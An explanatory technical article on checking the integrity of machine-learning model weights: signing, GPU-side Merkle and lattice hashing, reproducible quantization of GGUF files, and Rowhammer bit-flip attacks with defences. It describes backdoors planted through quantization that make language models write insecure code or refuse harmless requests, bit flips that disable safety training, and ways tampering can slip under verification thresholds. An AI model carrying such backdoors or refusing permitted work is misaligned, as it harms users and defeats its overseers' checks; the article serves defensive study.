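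Few firm numbers exist on how often models are signed, and the best available count predates OMS. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. A commit is a recorded change to a repository, so these signatures showed who had made a change but did not certify a finished release. Outsiders also could not easily check the signatures, because Hugging Face did not expose its users' public keys. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) relied on the site's own labels instead. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of models with OMS signatures, or of users who verify them.

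Few users probably verify signatures by hand, given the effort involved. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with checksums but leaves customers to check the signature themselves. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* instructs the customer to find out which version of the model NIM uses, download that version and its signature, fetch the certificate and run the tool. This verifies a fresh download, so the result applies to the copy that NIM is running only if the two are identical.

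Automatic enforcement would remove most of this work. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an early version of an add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running software across groups of machines. The add-on verifies a model before the program that uses it starts, and blocks the program if verification fails. It only covers programs that operators have labeled, so it won't check a program if they forget the label. It also reads the files only once, at the start, so it would miss changes made after that check.

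## Hashing the weights as they load onto the graphics processor

The Kubernetes add-on checks a model's files on disk, but the model runs from the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of a large network's arithmetic. A program usually copies the weights from storage into the main memory of the central processor (CPU), and then to the GPU over a connection called the PCIe bus. If the CPU hashes the file before the program loads it, the weights that reach the GPU may differ from those the CPU hashed.

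This is the time-of-check gap, a weakness MITRE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* describes for software in general. The simplest attack on a model needs only write access to the disk. The attacker waits until the digest has matched, then replaces the file before the loading program opens it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) adds that someone with access to the bus or to GPU memory could alter the weights after the CPU has verified them.

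A verifier can close most of this gap by hashing the weights after they reach the GPU. Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to do this, and they had two further reasons to move the work off the CPU. First, NVIDIA's GPUDirect can send data from storage straight to GPU memory, and a check on the CPU would force the data back onto the slower route through the CPU. Second, a CPU takes up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, which is a long delay for anyone checking a model before every use.

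### From a chain to a tree

A GPU is fast because thousands of small units work at the same time, but ordinary hashing can't use them. SHA-256 cuts the data into 64-byte pieces and processes them in order, combining each piece with the result of the previous step. The last result is the digest. Hashing one gibibyte (GiB, 2³⁰ bytes) takes about 16.8 million steps, and no step can start until the one before it has finished.

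A Merkle tree breaks up this chain. Sentry by default divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, so 1 GiB gives

2³⁰ / 2¹³ = 2¹⁷ = 131,072 blocks.

The GPU hashes each block separately to produce the leaves of the tree. It then joins the leaf digests in pairs and hashes each pair, reducing them to 65,536 digests, then 32,768, and so on. After 17 levels only the root remains, and it depends on every byte of the model. With enough units working at once, the longest chain of rounds falls from 16.8 million to fewer than 200, while total hashing rises by only about 2%.

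The tree also reduces the work needed for updates. If one block changes, its owner rehashes that block and then the 17 nodes on the path up to the root, using the unchanged neighbouring digest at each level. NVIDIA's *Improve Data Integrity and Security with Accelerated Hash Functions and Merkle Trees* explains how the same neighbouring digests can serve as a proof. For the 1 GiB model, a verifier who trusts the root can check a single block with 17 digests of 32 bytes each, or 544 bytes, without reading the other blocks.

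Supplying those neighbours requires storing the tree. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) describes this as a drawback for databases, where the memory needed grows with the number of rows. It matters less for weights because the blocks are large, so the whole tree for 1 GiB of weights takes about 8 MiB.

A publisher who knows which block changed can update the root with little computation. A verifier who suspects tampering must hash every block again to compute the root, because any of them could have changed. If the new root differs from the reference, a stored reference tree can locate the change. The verifier compares the two digests below the root with those in the reference tree, follows whichever differs, and repeats this at each level. After 17 levels, the verifier reaches the altered block, which holds 2,048 weights at four bytes each.

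A Merkle root differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same data, even when the tree uses SHA-256 throughout. The publisher and the verifier therefore have to agree on the block size and the construction. Sentry records the method beside each digest in the signed manifest.

### Adding digests together

Sentry also offers a lattice hash, which replaces the tree with addition. Facebook developed its version, LtHash, to keep copies of a configuration database consistent. The function turns each database row, together with its row number, into a long list of 16-bit numbers. It then adds the lists entry by entry and discards anything that overflows 16 bits. In Facebook's example, a database holds "apple", "orange" and "banana", and an update changes the second row to "peach". The new total is

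LtHash(new) = LtHash(old) − LtHash(2, "orange") + LtHash(2, "peach").

Suppose one entry of the old total is 65,000, and the matching entries for "orange" and "peach" are 900 and 2,000. Replacing "orange" with "peach" gives 65,000 − 900 + 2,000 = 66,100, and subtracting 65,536 for the overflow leaves 564. The update takes one subtraction and one addition per entry, however large the database is, and doesn't require storing a tree.

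Addition gives the same total in any order, so a GPU can add up digests as they become ready. Sentry uses this to add the digests of small tensors while it is still hashing large ones, which made one version of the lattice hash between 5% and 41% faster. The same property would let an attacker swap two blocks without changing the total, unless each block's position goes into its hash. Gan and Ghodsi write that they include the block's index to prevent this. But their pseudocode for the per-layer version attaches only the layer number, so a literal implementation would miss a swap of two blocks within one layer.

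The length of the digest is a more serious concern. Facebook's digests are 2,048 bytes long, and according to documentation for its code published by MrDocs, this smallest version provides more than 200 bits of security. Sentry's lattice digests are 64 bytes long, 32 times shorter, so that estimate doesn't apply to them, and Gan and Ghodsi give no estimate of their own. An attacker can look for replacement blocks whose digests add up to the required total, and a model with many blocks offers many combinations to try. Sentry's Merkle tree with SHA-256 looks like the safer choice for detecting deliberate tampering.

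### Three ways to read a scattered model

PyTorch, the software library that Sentry works with, stores each tensor in a single continuous block of GPU memory but puts different tensors wherever there is room. Gan and Ghodsi designed three ways to hash a model stored this way.

| Design | How it reads the weights | Extra memory for GPT2-XL | Digests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalesced | Copies all tensors into one continuous block first | 8,623 MB | One for the model |
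| Per-layer | Builds a separate tree for each tensor, then combines the roots | 54 MB | One per tensor and one for the model |
| In-place | Uses a lookup table to find each block where it already lies | 54 MB | One for the model |

The coalesced design doubles the memory that the model occupies, so it can't be used when the model nearly fills the GPU's memory. The in-place design was the fastest in most settings. In this design, each GPU thread hashes one block and uses a table to find where that block starts.

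All three designs hash only the tensors, so a verifier still needs an ordinary file check for the configuration file, the tokenizer and any chat template.

### Checking a fine-tuned model layer by layer

The per-layer design is usually the slowest of the three, but it allows a check that a single digest can't provide. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further for a new task, and engineers often freeze most layers during it. The digests of the frozen layers should then stay the same, although the digest of the whole model changes.

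Sentry computes a digest for each tensor, which it calls a "layer". VGG19, an image classifier with 19 layers of two tensors each in the usual sense, therefore has 38 digests. If a company downloads VGG19 and retrains only the last layer, it publishes a new record with 36 of the original digests and two new ones. A customer can compare that record with the original publisher's to confirm that 36 tensors are unchanged. If the digest for an early layer also differs, the company either retrained more than it admitted or received a model that had already been altered.

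The company also doesn't need to hash the whole model again after fine-tuning. In their slides, Gan and Ghodsi combine the two constructions, with a Merkle root for each tensor and a lattice sum for the model. The company subtracts the old digests of the retrained tensors from the sum and adds the new ones.

Per-layer digests don't help check the two retrained tensors, because nobody outside the company has reference digests for them. Those tensors could easily contain a backdoor, like the one in the last layers of the trojaned VGG-Face. If fine-tuning changes every layer, no digests match and the comparison can't show whether anyone tampered with the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular form of fine-tuning, is easier to check because it can leave the original weights unchanged and store its changes in a small separate set. Spoczynski and Melara point out that a verifier then has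 to check both sets and confirm that they belong together.

The extra digests take up little room. A signed record with a single digest is 558 bytes long, and one with a digest for every tensor ranges from 12 KB for VGG19 to 294 KB for ResNet152, an image classifier with 932 tensors. Signing the longest of these records took 38.4 milliseconds.

### How much faster

Gan and Ghodsi ran Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory, and compared it with Sigstore's ordinary hashing on a 64-core AMD processor. They tested five models, from ResNet152 with 60 million weights to GPT2-XL. The speedup from the in-place Merkle tree ranged from 11 times for the smaller GPT2 with SHA-256 to 269 times for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, another standard hash function. Sigstore's 26 seconds for GPT2-XL was also measured with SHA-3, so the GPU would need about a tenth of a second.

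SHA-256 had the smallest speedup, at most 30 times on this GPU in any design. Gan and Ghodsi attribute this to the CPU baseline, which is already fast because modern Intel and AMD processors have built-in instructions for SHA-256. The SHA-3 baseline has no such hardware support. Someone who checks models with SHA-256 on a recent CPU can therefore expect a speedup closer to 30 times than to 269. The best SHA-256 result came from an A100, a data-centre GPU with faster memory, which hashed GPT2-XL 52 times as fast as the CPU.

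The comparison also favours the GPU because the CPU baseline feeds the model through the hash function as one stream, which can use only one of the CPU's 64 cores. A Merkle tree would let a CPU split the work among its cores too, so part of the speed-up comes from the tree rather than the GPU. The experiments don't separate the two effects for SHA-256 or SHA-3.

Many current language models are far larger than the 8.6 GB GPT2-XL and are spread over several GPUs, a setup Gan and Ghodsi didn't test. They also ran GPUDirect in a compatibility mode that still passes the data through CPU memory, so they haven't shown how the check performs on the direct route that motivated it. Sentry's code runs only on NVIDIA hardware, but four different NVIDIA GPUs produced identical digests, which matters because a publisher may sign a model on one kind of GPU and a customer may check it on another.

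Even with these reservations, a check that takes a fraction of a second is fast enough to run every time a model loads. The time spent hashing is no longer a good reason to skip the check, since reading several gigabytes from disk takes longer.

### What Sentry assumes about the user

Gan and Ghodsi consider an attacker who alters a model at any point before it reaches GPU memory. The attacker may intercept the model on its way to or from a model hub, take over the hub, or change the files on the user's own storage. Sentry detects all three attacks because it hashes the weights after they reach GPU memory and compares the result with a record that the attacker can't sign.

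Sentry relies on the people who sign and verify the model being honest and on their machines being secure. An operator who wants to run an altered model can skip the check, or run it on a clean copy and then load the altered one. An intruder who controls the operator's software can do the same and report that the check passed. Sentry therefore protects users who want to know what they are running, but a customer who doubts the operator would need a report signed by the operator's hardware. Changes made in GPU memory after the check also go unnoticed until someone runs it again.

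To sign on the GPU, Sentry copies the publisher's private key into GPU memory, where an intruder on that machine might be able to read it. A publisher who keeps the key in a dedicated hardware device would have to either give up that protection or use Sentry only to compute the digests and sign them elsewhere.

### Intel's framework and the hardware it needs

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs want to remove the need to trust the operator's machine. Like Sentry, their framework hashes models on the GPU and builds Merkle trees, but its code is for Intel GPUs rather than NVIDIA ones. They plan to run it inside Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a processor feature that isolates a virtual machine from the computer's operator. TDX Connect would extend this protection to the GPU and encrypt traffic between the CPU and GPU.

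According to the paper, hashing on the GPU, faster verification and integration with PyTorch work on current hardware. Hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification, the two features that would free a customer from having to trust the operator, depend on TDX Connect.

They have published no measurements for the first group either. The "Performance Results" section of their paper is empty, and the speeds given elsewhere are estimates. They estimate that hashing 100 GB on a CPU takes several minutes, but their estimate for a collection of 10,000 models implies 36 to 72 seconds for the same amount. They also claim that hashing on the GPU takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. Sentry's best SHA-3 result is roughly 11 milliseconds per gigabyte, and just moving a gigabyte to the GPU would take about 31 milliseconds at the PCIe bus speed they give, 32 GB per second.

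Their sample code also shows that hashing on a GPU does not close the time-of-check gap by itself. It reads the model file, hashes the contents on the GPU, and then loads the model from disk again. An attacker could replace the file between the two reads, just as with a check on the CPU. The sample also marks the model as verified before comparing the hash with anything, and it checks signatures only if the caller supplies keys, so as printed it would accept any file from a caller who supplied none. These faults are in example code and would be easy to fix. The program should hash the copy in GPU memory that it is about to run, as Sentry does.

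This is harder when a model doesn't fit on one GPU. For that case, Spoczynski and Melara propose loading a chunk, hashing it and freeing the memory before loading the next. The final root is correct, but the earlier chunks are no longer in GPU memory and have to be loaded again before the model can run, which reopens the gap between hashing the weights and loading them for use. Their other proposal avoids this by having each of several GPUs hash the part of the model that it will run. The framework then combines the results into one root.

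Intel now describes TDX Connect as a feature that links protected environments on the CPU and GPU, and says that NVIDIA plans to support the underlying standard. A security advisory from Intel (2025) covers low-severity flaws in Xeon 6 processors with TDX Connect, so chips with the feature existed by December 2025. Support on both the CPU and GPU may be taking longer. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel's protection for the path between CPU and GPU in NVIDIA's DGX Rubin NVL8 system uses an "Encrypted Bounce Buffer". This is a staging area for encrypted data on its way to the GPU, whereas TDX Connect would give the GPU direct access to the protected memory.

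## Quantized copies whose bytes differ honestly

The checks so far all require the deployed weights to match the original byte for byte. People who run language models on their own computers usually have a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits and so can't match. They use these copies because a model with eight billion weights takes about 16 GB at two bytes a weight, which is too much for many laptops. A four-bit version of Llama-3-8B takes 4.58 GB, according to Debian's manual page for *llama-quantize*, a widely used quantization program.

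The program is part of llama.cpp, open-source software for running language models, and it writes GGUF files. Usually a third party runs it rather than the model's publisher. Even an honest conversion changes nearly every byte, so someone who downloads the result can't check it against the publisher's digest. Liu and Tsai investigated whether a downloader could instead check the file by repeating the conversion.

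### From weights to four-bit codes

The most widely used GGUF formats, called k-quants, compress the weights in groups. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, describe the procedure. The four-bit version takes 256 weights at a time and splits them into eight blocks of 32. It replaces each weight with a code from 0 to 15 and gives each block a scale and a minimum, so that

weight ≈ minimum + scale × code.

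Suppose a block had only four weights: −0.05, 0.02, 0.12 and 0.31. They span 0.36, so each of the 15 steps is 0.024. The nearest codes are 0, 3, 7 and 15, and the program that runs the model turns them back into −0.05, 0.022, 0.118 and 0.31. Two weights have changed slightly, and nobody can recover their exact values from the codes. A number-by-number comparison with the original would therefore show small differences throughout the model, whether or not anyone had tampered with it.

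The real program starts from an estimate like the one above, tries slightly different scales and keeps the one with the smallest total error, counting errors in some weights more heavily than in others. The person converting the model can guide this search with an importance matrix, a file of statistics collected by running the model on sample text (calibration data).

A format's name also doesn't fully specify how each tensor is stored. The popular Q4_K_M format uses four-bit codes for most tensors and more bits for some. Debian's manual lists options for changing the format of individual tensors, so two files labeled Q4_K_M can use different formats for the same tensor.

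### What a signature on the quantized file proves

If the converter signed the quantized file, users could detect any later change to it. But Liu and Tsai point out that the signature shows only who made the file, not whether it was converted faithfully from the original. A converter who inserted a backdoor could still produce a valid signature. An honest converter could also sign a backdoored file without knowing it. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that a compromised quantization tool can plant a backdoor during conversion without changing the source weights.

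To connect the quantized file to the signed original, somebody has to repeat the conversion and check whether it produces the same bytes, a process called re-derivation. The idea comes from reproducible builds, a movement in open-source software to let independent people compile the same source code into identical programs. *Reproducible Builds* (2021) explains that users can then trust a program even if an untrusted third party compiled it. At that time, the Debian operating system had made 95% of more than 30,000 packages reproducible.

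Repeating a conversion requires all its inputs. Liu and Tsai write the quantized file as Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E), where T is the conversion and the letters in brackets stand for five inputs:

| Input | What it includes | Where a verifier might find it |
|---|---|---|
| W, source weights | The full-precision file that the converter quantized | The converter's or the original publisher's repository |
| θ, recipe | The format of each tensor | The header of the quantized file |
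| C, calibration input | The importance matrix, if the converter used one | The converter's repository |
| M, other components | Tokenizer, chat template and descriptive metadata | The quantized file, and the original release for comparison |
| E, build environment | The quantizer's version, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor | GGUF has no standard field for it |

### Why the build environment matters

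The same program working on the same numbers can give different results on different computers, because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds this to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0088.

Compilers, which turn source code into processor instructions, sometimes merge a multiplication and an addition in this way to save time. This is called floating-point contraction. During the search for a scale, a tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly equal candidates is chosen, and a different scale can produce different codes. In the four-weight example, a weight of 0.01 would fall exactly halfway between codes 2 and 3, so even a tiny change in the scale would determine which code it got.

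The developer of ggufpacker, a tool for packaging the inputs of a conversion, had already reported this effect. Liu and Tsai reproduced it with a model of 1.5 billion weights on two machines, an arm64 Apple computer and an x86 Linux computer. On each machine, ten runs of the same program produced identical bytes. Three of the four formats they tried produced different bytes on the two machines. The exception was Q8_0, an eight-bit format that doesn't search for a scale.

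When two builds of a program differ only in details such as a timestamp or a folder name, the standard practice is to remove those details before comparing the builds. That doesn't work for quantized copies because the differences are in the weights themselves.

### A census of popular repositories

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, leaving 198 from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, usually the Q4_K_M version, and downloaded only its header. They checked whether an outsider could obtain the source weights and any importance matrix, and whether anything recorded the quantizer's version and the build environment.

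None of the 198 repositories recorded enough information for an exact re-derivation, but in 148 cases an outsider could get the source weights and any importance matrix the converter had used. This figure is generous because it counts the weights of whatever base model the repository names as the source, even when the model was fine-tuned after that. The count falls to 111 if the repository itself must include a full-precision GGUF file.

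Liu and Tsai found no record of the build environment anywhere, including in the model cards, the descriptive pages that accompany the files. Nineteen cards listed the llama.cpp release, 18 of them because two publishers include it in their standard template. None listed the compiler, processor type or contraction setting used for the conversion.

None of the 198 files passed, but this result is not as bad as it sounds. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. For 44 of the files, including those in Q8_0, Liu and Tsai hadn't established that the environment affects the result at all. These files failed because the test still required a record of it.

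The census also tested what the publishers had recorded, without trying to rebuild the files. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for ordinary software in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, calling a build reproducible if the same inputs give the same output, and verifiable if an outsider can also recover those inputs. They tried to rebuild packages from four public software registries using only what an outsider could find. Depending on the registry, between 53% and 87% of the completed rebuilds matched, not counting differences in packaging details and non-executable files. The main obstacle was finding the right version of the source code. For GGUF files, the source weights are often easy to find, but information about how somebody converted them is missing.

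### Rebuilding eight published files

A verifier without a record of the environment can still guess it and rebuild the file. If any guess yields exactly the published bytes, the file is verified, because a wrong guess would have practically no chance of reproducing a tampered file. Liu and Tsai tried this on four repositories from the census, all uploaded by bartowski. This uploader publishes the full-precision weights and the importance matrix, and names the llama.cpp release. Liu and Tsai rebuilt two files from each repository, one in Q4_K_M and one in Q8_0.

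Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one of the eight files. They then supplied two missing inputs, the exact format of each tensor and the contraction setting. For the Q4_K_M version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, the results on the arm64 machine show what each input contributed:

| Inputs used | Tensors that matched, out of 335 |
|---|---|
| Model card only | 140 |
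| Model card and tensor formats | 193 |
| Model card and contraction turned off | 260 |
| Model card and both | 335 |

With both inputs, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five on arm64. The formats were in the header of each published file, so the verifier had to guess only the environment. That took no effort on x86, because the standard x86 build of this llama.cpp release doesn't use contraction. Liu and Tsai conclude that someone willing to guess can re-derive at least three of the 198 files in the census. The true number is unknown because they tried only a few repositories and chose an uploader who discloses more than most.

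The file that failed on both machines came from an older release of llama.cpp, which tailors the quantization code to the processor of the computer that compiles it. Of six configurations tested, the best reproduced 170 of the file's 339 tensors. In each of the other two files that failed on arm64, only one tensor differed, and only in blocks where every weight was zero. The arm64 and x86 machines stored different codes for these blocks, but the codes stood for the same numbers. A verifier who compared the decoded weights instead of the stored bytes would accept both files, which would give arm64 as many matches as x86.

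These comparisons covered only the tensors. When someone converts a model using an importance matrix, the program writes the matrix file's path on that person's computer into the metadata, so a digest of the whole converted file would vary with that path. Leaving out the metadata avoids this problem but also leaves out the chat template and the tokenizer, which a verifier has to compare with the original release separately.

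Liu and Tsai had less success reproducing the importance matrix. For one model, they had the full-precision weights, the name of the release and the same sample text that the uploader had used. When they recomputed the matrix, none of its 186 sets of importance values matched the original exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but using the new matrix in the conversion changed 141 of 335 tensors. A verifier therefore needs the original matrix, not just a description of how the converter made it.

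*Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) provides an independent case in which rebuilding worked. Patodiya rebuilt five files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, that had failed all 164 programming tasks in a benchmark. The metadata showed no sign of an importance matrix, so Patodiya converted the original weights without one. Every tensor matched in all five files, which meant that nobody had corrupted or altered them during conversion. They failed because the conversion was too crude for such small models. With an importance matrix and the same tensor formats, one of the models solved between 76 and 113 tasks at three levels of quantization.

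The first version of Patodiya's study reported the same files as defective conversions because it compared them with files from other distributors, who had used different recipes. Even after rebuilding the files with the right recipe, Patodiya at first found that every one differed, because the comparison hashed the tensors in the order each file stored them. A verifier could easily repeat either mistake, which could lead to a false accusation of tampering.

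### When a mismatch proves tampering

What a mismatch proves depends on how many different files an honest conversion can produce. If the first four inputs are fixed and every environment a verifier might use gives the same bytes, there is only one such file. A verifier with the right inputs can then conclude that a published file isn't a faithful conversion if it differs from the rebuilt one by even a single weight.

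If the environments produce different bytes, a mismatch may occur without tampering. A verifier who knows all the plausible environments can rebuild the file in each and accept any match. But Liu and Tsai rebuilt one older file four times, with two settings on each of two machines, and got three different files, none of which matched the published one. They had no reason to suspect the uploader. The most likely explanation was an environment they hadn't tried, but they couldn't determine which one from the model card.

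A verifier in this position must decide how much difference to tolerate. Liu and Tsai investigated whether honest differences can be distinguished from tampering. They decoded the weights of two versions of a model, subtracted one from the other, and divided each difference by the standard deviation of the weights in its tensor. In one Q4_K_M file, changing the contraction setting altered 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. A tamperer who changes a weight's code by one step typically moves that weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as far.

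A simple test would therefore count the weights that have moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. In five pairs of honest conversions, between 0.018% and 0.19% of the weights moved that far. A verifier who doesn't know which environment the converter used has to set the threshold at the largest figure, 0.19%, to avoid false alarms. At that threshold, the test caught every model in which Liu and Tsai had altered at least 0.2% of the weights by one step at random positions.

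A dishonest converter can hide changes below that threshold. If an honest conversion in the same environment would produce large differences in only 0.018% of the weights, most of the allowance is left for tampering. In the 1.5-billion-weight model used, up to about two million altered weights could pass. A verifier who knows the environment but can't recreate it could lower the threshold, which would reduce that number to about 200,000.

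The 0.2% figure depends on this calibration, which covered one family of models and a handful of environments. Each additional environment that the verifier has to allow for could increase the figure. Liu and Tsai suggest also checking the largest single change in the model, which catches a few big edits that a count would miss. But they found that an attacker who targets particular weights can change a model's answers and evade all their statistics, so they present these measurements as a description of the problem and don't recommend tolerance as a defence.

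Re-deriving a random sample of the file doesn't solve the problem either, because a sample is likely to miss a small number of changes, as with the face-recognition model.

### One compiler setting and a fuller manifest

The better solution is to make honest conversions produce identical bytes. On the two machines that Liu and Tsai tested, turning off contraction when compiling the quantizer made the files match in all four formats. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which was too small to distinguish from no change. They measured this for only one model in one format, but the increase looks small beside that from quantization itself. Debian's manual puts the perplexity increase from converting Llama-3-8B to Q4_K_M at 0.1754, about 30 times as much, though on a different model.

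A developer proposed the setting to the llama.cpp project in July 2026, and the proposal was still open in September. If the project adopts it, future conversions will be easier to check, but files already published will not change. Verifiers will still need to know the quantizer's version, and the blocks of zeros show that the type of processor can matter even with contraction off.

Liu and Tsai therefore also propose a fuller manifest, signed by whoever converts the model. It would contain digests of the source weights and the importance matrix, the format of each tensor, the build environment and the other components. An ordinary signed manifest might list an importance matrix among the files in the folder, but it doesn't show that the converter used that matrix to make a particular quantized file. None of the signing and provenance specifications they examined requires this link.

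Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish their results in a public log, so most users wouldn't have to. If an honest conversion has only one possible result, a single honest rebuilder can expose a bad file. The work seems manageable, since Liu and Tsai ran their experiments, with models of up to 14 billion weights, on one Apple computer and one workstation. But converters would have to publish their full-precision files and importance matrices, and volunteers would have to rebuild thousands of models.

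The manifest also shows only which inputs the converter used, not whether they were good. The full-precision GGUF file is often the converter's own translation of the publisher's weights, so a verifier has to check that translation too. Liu and Tsai checked it for one model and reproduced the file exactly. A converter could also choose a harmful importance matrix, and re-deriving the quantized file would reproduce its effects.

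A company that deploys a model can avoid much of this problem by doing its own quantization. It can verify the publisher's signature on the full-precision weights, convert them with a quantizer it trusts, and keep a digest of the result. It can then check every copy it deploys against that digest in the ordinary way.

### A faithful conversion of a malicious original

Re-derivation can't help if the source weights are the problem. Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves normally in full precision and misbehaves only once quantized. They demonstrated this with three language models and nine k-quant formats. Depending on the version, the quantized model wrote insecure code, inserted content of the attacker's choice or refused harmless requests. Liu and Tsai failed to reproduce the attack in one preliminary attempt on a small model, but that is too little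 evidence to cast doubt on the original result.

In this attack the converter does nothing wrong. The attacker's signature on the source weights is valid, and an independent rebuilder gets an identical quantized file. Testing the original model doesn't help either. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that an evaluation at full precision never performs the conversion that activates the backdoor. Whoever deploys the model should therefore test the quantized version they intend to run. This would also catch files like those in the Ollama library, which were exact conversions but still didn't work.

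*ReQOR* (2026) proposes a way to repair such models for someone who has the suspect full-precision weights and a quantized copy but no clean version of either. The full-precision model still behaves normally, so its computations can guide the repair. Some other defences round the weights differently from the standard quantizer, and Liu and Tsai note that the result no longer matches an exact re-derivation. Anyone who uses such a defence has to publish it as part of the recipe, or others won't be able to tell the repaired file from a tampered one.

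## Weights altered in memory while the model runs

A model's weights can change after a verifier has confirmed the publisher's signature and hashed the weights on the graphics processor. The weights stay in memory while the model runs, and cosmic radiation or electromagnetic interference occasionally flips a bit there from 0 to 1 or back. Attackers can also flip bits on purpose, for example with Rowhammer, a family of attacks in which an ordinary program disturbs memory it has no permission to write to. These changes don't affect the file on disk, so hashing it again doesn't detect them.

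Accidental bit flips seldom do much harm, but deliberate ones are far more damaging. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which 100 random flips reduced an image classifier's accuracy by less than 1%. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that disable a language model's safety training with between 5 and 25 flips. *LM-Fix* treats accidental and deliberate flips alike, which makes sense because a verifier can't tell from a flipped bit what caused it.

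### One flipped bit

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first demonstration of Rowhammer on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. In the test, two users took turns on the same GPU, and one tampered with the other's image classifier. Flipping a single bit cut the classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Across five image models, Lin and colleagues report accuracy drops of 56% to 80%.

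One bit can matter this much because the bits of a stored number have very different values. In an eight-bit weight, flipping the lowest bit of 5 gives 4, but flipping the top bit gives −123.

In July 2025 NVIDIA urged customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, The Hacker News (2025) reported. On these cards ECC adds one byte to every 16 bytes of data, which the GPU uses to check the data at each read. ECC can correct one flipped bit in the 16 bytes and detect two. GPUHammer had produced only isolated flips, so ECC would have corrected them all. However, ECC takes up 6.25% of the card's memory and slows models by up to 10%, and some cloud providers let customers turn it off.

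The remedy held for about a year. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four of NVIDIA's workstation cards and produced up to 23,500 times as many flips per gigabyte as GPUHammer had. With ECC off, they saw so many flips that several sometimes landed in the same 16 bytes, with 387 cases of two flips together and two cases of three. Three flips can cause ECC to "correct" the wrong bit, and the GPU then treats the corrupted data as sound.

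They then turned ECC on, which was possible only on the A6000. The attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. They also found a silent error that ECC had let through. Even when ECC detected two flips, the GPU kept using the bad data for about 10 milliseconds before it stopped.

Lin and colleagues used these errors to crash the GPU and to take full control of the host computer. For a model's owner, losing control of the computer is worse than a flipped weight, because the intruder can then rewrite any weight directly and alter the program that checks the weights.

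The same attack produced no flips on the tested cards with high-bandwidth memory, the type used in data-centre GPUs such as the A100, or on the newer cards tested with the same type of memory as the A6000. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but no longer as a complete remedy. According to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, NVIDIA also advises customers to restrict the GPU's access to the host's memory and to monitor error counts. A driver update alone doesn't fix the problem. ECC is still worth using because it corrects isolated flips and detects most of the others.

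### A two-bit check value for each group

Software can add its own checks. RADAR, which Li and colleagues designed for image classifiers with eight-bit weights, divides each layer's weights into groups and stores a two-bit check value for each group. The check values are kept in memory on the processor chip, and Li and colleagues assume an attacker can't alter that memory. Each time the processor fetches weights from main memory, it recomputes their check values and compares them with the stored ones, so almost no time passes between checking a weight and using it.

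The check value comes from M, the sum of the weights in the group:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, so −0.4 becomes −1, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. This example uses four weights, though real groups are much larger. The weights 5, −3, 12 and 2 sum to 16, which gives 0 for both bits. The last two columns of the table show the result if the program negates −3 before adding it.

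| Top bits flipped | Weights in memory | M | S_A, S_B | M with the second weight negated | S_A, S_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, −3, 12, 2 | 16 | 0, 0 | 22 | 0, 0 |
| That of 5 | −123, −3, 12, 2 | −112 | **1, 1** | −106 | **1, 1** |
| Those of 5 and −3 | −123, 125, 12, 2 | 16 | 0, 0 | −234 | **1, 0** |

Flipping a weight's top bit always changes the weight by 128, up or down. Any odd number of flips therefore changes S_B. Two flips in the same direction move the sum by 256, which changes S_A but not S_B. Two flips in opposite directions cancel, so the plain sum does not reveal them. Negating one of the two weights in the sum makes their changes add instead of cancel, which reveals both flips.

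RADAR uses a secret 16-bit key, different for each layer, to choose which weights to negate. This sign mask changes which pairs of flips cancel, so an attacker can't predict them, but some pairs still go undetected. If the key had negated 12 instead of −3, flipping the top bits of 5 and 12 would have left the sum at −8, and the check would have missed a pair that the plain sum catches. With a random key, the check misses two top-bit flips in the same group about half the time.

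Interleaving makes it harder for an attacker to put two flips in the same group. RADAR builds each group from weights that are far apart in the layer. At a spacing of eight, one group would hold the weights at positions 0, 8, 16 and so on. The spacing can also be secret. When Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who added ten extra flips to cancel the first ten, detection dropped sharply without interleaving but stayed high with it.

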